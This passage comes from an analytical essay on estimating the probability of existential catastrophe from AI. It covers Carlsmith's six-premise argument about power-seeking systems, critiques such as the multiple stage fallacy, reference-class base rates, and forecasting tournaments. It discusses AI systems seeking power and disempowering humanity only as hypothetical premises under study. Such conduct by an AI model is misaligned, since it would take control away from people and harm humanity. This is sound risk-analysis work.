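| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 | 0.3 |
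| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | 17 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 8 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 14 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | 15 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 46 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 57 |

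People can agree on the total risk but disagree about the steps that lead to it. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but that, if people could build them and alignment proved hard, a major failure was almost certain. The anonymous reviewer expected the systems to arrive but thought people would learn from smaller accidents how to prevent major failures. If we assume that APS systems are feasible, Wallace's estimate rises to about 17%, above Nanda's 14%, while the anonymous reviewer's barely changes.

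Incentives explain little of the disagreement. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, roughly 108 times Garfinkel's product. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5 in that gap, disempowerment for about 3.2 and feasibility for about 2.6. Incentives, major failure and catastrophe together account for the remaining 2.6. Garfinkel thought that selecting for AI that doesn't seek power might prove easy in practice, while Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard and doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. Thorstad reached a tiny total mostly by giving 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment.

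The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the early steps. Their medians imply a probability twice as high as his for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty combined, but about fifty times lower for major failure, disempowerment and catastrophe combined. So they mostly accepted that people would build dangerous systems and find them hard to align, but expected the damage to stop well short of a takeover. Their 40% for the last premise also matters, though it is hard to treat as a forecast because whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

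The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. Part of that gap may come from using medians, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070. That question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, uses a different threshold for the AI, and doesn't require all six premises, so the 6% doesn't contradict the 1%. The 6% is the better guide to how dangerous they think AGI would be.

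### What happens after a warning

The dispute over disempowerment is largely about how the world would respond to a serious accident. Soares doubts that the world would get the chance to respond, because he thinks that only a narrow range of AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and that developers might pass through this range very quickly. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. Covid was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't lead governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Companies have far more money at stake in AI than a few academics have in such research.

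Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that turned people against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone contained it, he would expect research bans, intense international coordination and perhaps threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an accident might be enough to change course, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be capable of that much harm and no more.

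The estimate for disempowerment depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities grow. If they grow slowly, several accidents may happen between the first trillion dollars of damage and the point of no return. If they grow fast, the major failure and the takeover may be the same event, and the probability of disempowerment given a major failure should be close to 100%. Someone unsure which will happen needs to average the estimates for the two cases, weighting each by how likely that case is once a major failure has occurred.

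### The multiple stage fallacy

A more general objection is that multiplying steps produces low numbers whatever the subject. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

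Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't fully assume the earlier steps are true when they estimate the later ones. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the product falls each time someone adds a step.

The failure to condition is easiest to see when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI competently. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance of happening in a competent world and an 80% chance in an incompetent one. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 13%. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably an incompetent one, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If the first five have happened, the chance of the sixth is almost 80%. Someone who used 50%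 for every step would get a total about eight times too low while believing they had been suitably uncertain.

Silver's forecast shows that one such correction may not be enough. If he had given the last two stages a combined 74% and left the first four at 50% each, his total would have risen only to 4.6%. To get a much higher total, he would have needed higher numbers for the early stages too. One surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, but it should make us suspicious of assigning 50% to all six stages.

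Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he worries comes mostly from the method. If people tend to give each step about 50%, a six-step argument will produce about 1.6% and a three-step argument about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

Carlsmith had seen this objection coming. His report lists the same three biases, and an appendix repeats the argument in three steps:

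- APS systems are feasible by 2070: 65%.
- Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than tempting ones that do: 35%.
- The systems that do seek power cause an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The total is again about 5%. This agreement is weak reassurance, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version and admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

Estimates from people who hadn't seen Carlsmith's answers would be more informative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%. He later thought his probability for major failure was too low and moved to about 4%. But Shah used the same six premises, so if the format biases people towards low totals, it would have biased him too.

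Two people estimated the risk in two ways, and their results are some evidence that using more steps lowers the answer. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, even though he was on guard against this problem. Kokotajlo, who also raised the problem in his review, got 44% by multiplying his steps but gave an overall estimate of 65%. Some of these gaps may come from catastrophes that fall outside the premises, and Soares chose his numbers quickly. Neither case shows which answer is nearer the truth, since a direct estimate may be too high.

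### In defence of splitting

The chain rule is a theorem, so the fallacy can only come from the probabilities people put into it. A direct estimate can also mislead, because a vivid story about AI taking over can feel plausible as a whole even when it depends on several doubtful events. Listing those events exposes the problem. Carlsmith argues in his report that using very few premises, or none, may hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. He is also generally skeptical of any forecast that amounts to one very specific way things could go.

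A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters, recalled in a comment reproduced under Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters split questions into steps all the time and that nobody thought it inaccurate. Their questions were usually about politics over the next year or so, and they later learned how accurate their forecasts had been. Nobody has had that feedback on a six-step argument about 2070, so the forecasters' practice supports splitting questions in general more than it supports doing so here.

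Splitting can also push estimates up. If someone lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each only a 20% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 74%. People who want a particular answer can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps to a chain or raise it by adding routes to a list.

Carlsmith told Soares that the right number of steps depends on the argument. The claim that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, combines several unlikely events, so anyone estimating its probability should multiply the probabilities of the steps. Where a hidden factor links the steps, he would make that factor a premise. Silver, for example, could have asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely Trump was to win the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

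It is less clear what the hidden factor would be for AI. Carlsmith sees little reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how competently society responds. He suggests the link may be in our knowledge instead. If alignment turns out to be as hard as Yudkowsky predicted, that is some evidence that he understands the subject, and so a reason to take his other predictions more seriously. This would justify raising the later probabilities even if the events had no common cause.

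Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, because his premises miss some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one that nobody found attractive. He would add one or two percentage points for these catastrophes. He doesn't think the premises about enormous damage and disempowerment exclude much, because any takeover of the kind he has in mind involves one and then the other. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of catastrophe altogether, including those in which people use AI to seize power.

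### Which outcome is the default

Soares thinks better numbers wouldn't be enough to fix Carlsmith's argument. The six-step version assumes that humanity loses only if everything goes wrong, while Soares thinks humanity survives only if several things go right. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is technically fairly easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and deal with it competently. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These are not Soares's own estimates. He uses them to show that this calculation looks just as careful as Carlsmith's.

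Carlsmith's appendix includes versions phrased in terms of survival, but they don't answer this objection. In these versions, humanity is safe if APS systems are infeasible, or if incentives are weak, or if alignment is manageable, or if any other step in the original argument fails. This is the same argument with each step negated, so it still gives a 95% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that Soares's example depends on survival needing all three conditions, which can't be certain. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve a fairly easy problem. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer, developed this objection in a later exchange. If any one failure is enough to doom humanity, then having less than 20 years to prepare must make extinction likely even when alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent. To believe that, one has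 to think that competent researchers would fail to solve a fairly easy problem in that time, and probably also that AI systems will by default care nothing for human survival and will pursue broad goals that lead them to grab power. A pessimist who rejects Carlsmith's chain of assumptions because any single failure would be fatal therefore has to defend several assumptions too.

The replies are right about the example, but they don't show that Carlsmith's frame is the correct one. The two frames can give very different risks from the same probabilities. Soares's illustrative numbers put the chance of failure at 50% for time, 25% for easy alignment and 40% for competent research. Assuming for simplicity that these three conditions are independent, someone who thinks disaster requires all three failures multiplies these chances and gets a risk of 5%. Someone who thinks survival requires all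 three successes gets 77.5%.

| Number of failures | Probability | Risk if disaster needs three failures | Risk if survival needs three successes | Risk judged case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| One | 45% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Two | 27.5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Three | 5% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Total risk** | | **5%** | **77.5%** | **25%** |

The two totals differ only because of the mixed cases, where some things go right and others go wrong. These cases have a combined probability of 72.5%, and they all count as safe in the steps-to-disaster frame and as fatal in the steps-to-survival frame. The last column uses invented judgments of how dangerous each case would be, which give a total of 25%. If the conditions tended to succeed or fail together, mixed cases would be less likely and the two totals would be closer.

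The most likely single failure in this example is that researchers have too little time, even though they are competent and alignment is fairly easy. This combination, which has a probability of 22.5%, is the one Violet Hour finds hard to call fatal. It adds 22.5 percentage points to the total risk if it always leads to catastrophe, but only 2.25 if humanity would survive it 90% of the time.

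## Base rates, starting points and the objection that no estimate is possible

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps relies heavily on judgment, so some people prefer to start from how often similar things have ended badly. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate, and the set of past cases it comes from a reference class. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case at hand.

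In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AGI. Five of them give a rate for human extinction. The figures below cover the first fifty years after such an AI appears, so they are conditional on its arrival.

| Reference class | What the rate measures | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
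| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next one causes extinction, given that none has so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious or fatal defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
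| **All classes, weighted** | | | **3.8%** | **0.03%** |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species, then to the other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. His two overall averages, one ordinary and one geometric, differ by a factor of more than 100, because an ordinary average stays high as long as one class is high, while a geometric mean falls sharply if any class is close to zero. For example, 6.7% and 0.005% have an ordinary average of 3.4% and a geometric mean of 0.2%. His estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

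### How the rates arise

No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the chance for the next one zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption about an unknown rate, which implies a 50% chance before any evidence. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2n + 2). His figures imply about nine categories of invention that people might once have feared, which gives 5%. Counting the same history as about 81 individual inventions lowers the chance to 0.6%. The prior also matters. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula, uses 1/(n + 2) and gives about 9% and 1.2%. Freitas-Groff expects his figures for inventions to be too high, because they ignore everything else we know about human survival.

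The species class is even more sensitive to what counts as a case. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. The average for a great ape is then about 6%, and for one of the 450 or so primate species it is about 0.1%. Dividing by the number of apes seems wrong for superintelligence, which would be far more capable than everything else on the planet, because humans are the only ape that fits that description. On the other hand, people will at least try to design AI to be good for them, whereas humans were not designed to be good for mammoths.

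Harm from AI so far is very little help in estimating the risk from superintelligence. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen deadly incidents, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal says that extrapolating from these deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the estimate would apply only to current technology.

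Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that a superhuman AI would control, using comparisons such as the land humans occupy and the assets of companies and governments. His averages were 16% and 26%. He suggests that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, lies between these figures and those for extinction. But a share of resources isn't a probability of disaster, since government spending equals about 44% of US GDP and citizens haven't permanently lost control. AI could likewise run a fifth of the economy on human instructions.

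### Changing the class

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much the base rate depends on the reference class. If the class is major inventions since agriculture, the base rate is about 0%, because there have been about a hundred and none killed everyone. If the class is early human species that gave rise to a more intelligent one, the base rate is about 100%, because this happened about a dozen times and the more intelligent species then wiped out the earlier one. Alexander endorses neither number, but uses them to illustrate what users of the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a reference class that suits its own view.

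Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. By his figures, the more weight someone puts on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

Failed prophecies are another possible reference class. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, notes that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This record is a good reason to distrust prophets, but it is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. The class also mixes warnings based on scripture with warnings based on how a machine works. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that most predicted catastrophes don't happen and that it is usually sensible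 to expect things to carry on, but argues that this default fails when there is no relevant precedent.

### Dividing up every future

Another check is to list all the possible outcomes of AGI without overlap and require their probabilities to sum to 100%. This exposes inconsistencies that arise when people judge each outcome separately. Someone might give 30% to an AI takeover, 30% to a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, 20% to an AI-assisted war that ends civilisation, and 60% to a good outcome. Each figure may sound reasonable, but they sum to 140%.

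The contest entry that put existential risk from AGI by any route at about 12% used a partition of this kind. It took forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe from the forecasting site Metaculus and adjusted them to assume AGI by 2070, which gave a 26% chance of catastrophe. It then set out 16 scenarios that differed in how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the AI was aligned. For each, it assessed how likely a catastrophe was to come from loss of control and whether humanity would recover.

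| Cause of catastrophe | Humanity never recovers | Humanity recovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other, such as engineered pandemics | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| **Total** | **11.7%** | **14.3%** | **26.0%** |

The remaining 74% covers futures with no such catastrophe, and small mismatches in the table come from rounding. Catastrophes from loss of control are more often permanent (63%, against 36% for other catastrophes), but the others are nearly twice as likely, so the two groups contribute about equally to existential risk. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, raising the 5.7% figure means lowering at least one of the others.

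Any numbers that add up will pass this test, even if they are badly chosen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) calls a similar division "an accounting identity". It also points out that people could permanently lose meaningful control through gradual institutional change, without a catastrophe. A division that begins with catastrophes can easily count such futures in the safe 74%.

We also can't assign every possible future the same probability. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". One way to read this is that if there are 100 possible futures, extinction has about a 1% chance. Scott Alexander responds with the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and we could think of dozens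 of other harmless explanations, but a longer list would not make the ship any safer.

### Which starting point is neutral?

Many people think an extraordinary claim should start with a low probability. Human extinction has never happened, and it would require nearly everyone to die at around the same time. But the starship has no record of killing anyone either, and few people would start close to zero when estimating its danger. Alexander also recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors treated one answer as the default without a reason, saying there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between people when nobody had yet studied the question.

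A very low starting probability is also harder to justify when the estimate assumes that superintelligent AI has been built. Building a machine far more intelligent than any human is much of what makes the story extraordinary, and once we assume it has happened, the world can no longer simply carry on as before.

Others argue that a 5% risk is as bold a claim as a 95% risk, because it implies 95% confidence that things will go well. The two estimates are equally far from 50% in log-odds, so they are equally bold only for someone who starts at 50%. The table shows how much the evidence has to change the odds of catastrophe from three starting points, two of them close to Freitas-Groff's averages.

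| Starting probability | Change in odds needed to reach 5% | Change in odds needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | × 175 | × 63,000 |
| 4% | × 1.3 | × 456 |
| 50% | ÷ 19 | × 19 |

So the argument about boldness is about the starting point. A comment under the post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* jokes that whoever chooses the baseline and assigns the burden of proof "is the sovereign".

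Alexander says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He uses this rule against people who say that the future is radically uncertain and then conclude that it will be fine. 50% may be the right starting point for someone who knows nothing, but the rule can't apply to every statement about AI. "AI kills everyone", "AI permanently rules over living humans" and "humans stay in charge" can't each have a probability of 50%. We also know more about extinction than about bloxors. Alexander's own estimate for extinction from AI is 33%, which he defends as the result of thinking about the question.

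Ignorance isn't automatically reassuring, though. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares the situation to running a company's software security. If you think the system is almost certainly insecure, hearing that you don't fully understand it shouldn't comfort you. The analogy works if a mistake with superhuman AI leads to extinction by default. The post assumes it does, but that is much of what people disagree about.

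None of these starting points is neutral. For extinction given superintelligence, a few per cent seems easier to defend than 0.01% or 50%. The 0.01% figure is based on hazards such as asteroids, which don't pursue goals, and the 50% figure depends on how we divide up the outcomes. But arguments about alignment and control could easily change the odds tenfold in either direction, and a tenfold increase would turn a probability of 4% into 29%.

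### The case against any number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI should have no role in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or offering a subjective judgment.

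Car insurers can estimate risk by counting past accidents, and using a different set of accidents might change the estimate by about 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails for AI because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That seems too strong for loss of control, since the history of other species is at least weak evidence about what happens to less capable beings. But a reference class that yields anything from 0.1% to 50% can't support a precise estimate.

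Astronomers can deduce the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Engineers can also break down a nuclear accident that has never happened into failures of individual parts, and estimate its risk from those. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method assumes engineers can specify in advance how the system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

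That leaves subjective judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show these judgments are reliable, partly because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, identifying the better one under a common scoring rule would take around 100 million forecasts.

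This result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. We can therefore detect exaggerated risk estimates for events that people could survive and count, but we can't test whether skill at judging those events carries over to superintelligence.

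The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that nothing could show a p(doom) to be wrong. In 1662, John Graunt used London's death records to estimate that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check this against later records. By contrast, a p(doom) of 30% is compatible with both survival and extinction. The same is true of any single forecast, but weather forecasters make hundreds, which we can check as a group. The essay also borrows the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that calling a probability a personal belief doesn't remove the need for a reference class. We still have to decide whether AI-caused extinction is a case of technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or something else.

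Harford asks what p(doom) estimates are for. People make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not improve a decision. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a correct p(doom) would leave out how the catastrophe would happen and what might prevent it. Harford also reports that Hinton told CNN such estimates were wild guesses and told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable".

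It is also unclear how much safety effort an estimate assumes. As a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. An estimate that is low because it assumes a strong safety effort is not evidence that the effort is unnecessary.

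### Decisions without an agreed number

Hickman (2024), who was then working at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities for unique and rare events can be useful for policy, including alongside scenario planning. Such probabilities also let people track who has been right about AI progress, which is hard to do with vague predictions.

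Governments also have to act as if the risk were high or low, even if they never estimate it. Suppose a safety law would do as much harm as losing 0.1% of everything humanity values, and would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth. The law has positive expected value if the risk is above 1%. A government that rejects it because the risk is unknowable makes the same choice as one that thinks the risk is below 1%. By that test, the law is worth passing at either 5% or 40%, so a government doesn't have to decide between those estimates. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher working on AI risk recommends finding such thresholds first, since p(doom) matters only for particular decisions.

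Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a government needs to justify its restrictions to the people those restrictions burden, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't justify them. They want policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

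The Cosmos Institute points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a single overall probability, and recommends cheap, reversible measures and agreed thresholds for observable harm. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for concern on the grounds that superintelligence could arrive soon and we can't be confident of surviving it for long. This argument needs very little precision and is enough to justify research and preparation. But it can't settle whether to halt AI development, which might be worthwhile at a 20% risk but not at 0.1%.

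Replacing numbers with words also makes disagreement harder to see. Alexander complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. People also disagree about which numbers are high, but a stated number at least lets critics see what they disagree with. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is about a thousand times too high for that label.

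### Ranges and degrees of ignorance

A compromise is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range with no preferred value inside it. Someone who puts the risk between 2% and 30% can support the safety law in the example above, because the whole range is over the 1% threshold. If the law cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 10%, which falls inside the range, so the range wouldn't settle whether to support the law. Jackson and colleagues describe a related method in which assessors place AI risks in bands and record the assumptions behind them. People still have to choose the ends of a range or band, and an honest range of 0.01% to 60% would settle few decisions.

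Lohn suggests separating the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance, or 4/6. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for a star by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/3.

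By this method, a 25% chance of catastrophe could describe someone with 25% evidence for, 75% against and no ignorance, or someone with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. To distinguish these two cases, Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. He admits the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

A decision based on expected value also needs a single probability, and the second person's probability depends on how they treat their ignorance. It is 25% if they set the ignorance aside, as Lohn's formula does, and 49.9% if they split it evenly between catastrophe and safety.

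## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most surveys on AI risk ask for quick answers and offer no reward for accuracy. A forecasting tournament pays people to think longer, explain their reasoning and argue with those who disagree. If estimates differ mainly because people answer hastily or haven't heard the other side's case, a tournament should bring the estimates closer together.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

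The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, including about 30 AI experts. In the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations good enough to persuade others to change their views.

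Everyone estimated the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered some of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. Karger described the four stages to 80,000 Hours:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
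3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and wrote about five million words in all.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other participants would say, and gave prizes for good written arguments. They could therefore reward people for understanding and persuading the other side, but not for being right about extinction.

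Hadshar gives the final medians for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, since both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. They presumably agreed because there are records to estimate it from. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile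 civilisation is.

Neither event in the table includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive. Two of the main arguments for the low extinction figures were that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Those arguments are reasonable, but they give no reason to think such a takeover is unlikely.

The experts were also an unusual sample. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted a passage from the tournament's report, which says that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared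 with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The experts' estimates of 12% and 3% therefore come from a small, self-selected group.

### Why months of argument changed so little

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have combined to produce agreement on good predictions, but did not.

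The experts and superforecasters made fairly similar forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected the world to absorb very capable AI gradually, under regulation. Someone with that view can accept the arguments for rapid technical progress without becoming much more worried.

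Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. People who weighed evidence ideally should have learned from each other's estimates and revised their own. The paper suggests that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

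The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to begin with superintelligence in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to excuse, since participants had spent months reading them. The finding also concerns only the worried participants, so it can't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

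The short-run questions also gave neither group much reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants didn't have those results in 2022.

The format may also have made it harder for participants to change each other's minds, because they debated mostly in written comments. One participant recalled in a comment on the announcement that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, that replies often took more than a week, and that most of their dozen teammates were anonymous. Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and that they kept wanting to set up calls.

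### A group of strong forecasters with high estimates

Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety (2022), a small group with strong records on public forecasting sites, published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. Eleven members gave a combined 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no earlier catastrophe stopped people from developing advanced AI. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest in log-odds.

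We can't compare the 25% directly with the superforecasters' 2.13%, which is for global catastrophe. Estimates that assume AGI by 2070 are more comparable, because the tournament's follow-up survey defined AGI almost exactly as Samotsvety's question did. The table also includes the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises for Good Judgment in 2023.

| Group | Event, given AGI by 2070 | Estimate |
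|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (78) | Human extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts (23) | Human extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 | 6% |
| Samotsvety (11) | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 38% |
| Samotsvety members not previously committed to effective altruism (5) | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 23% |

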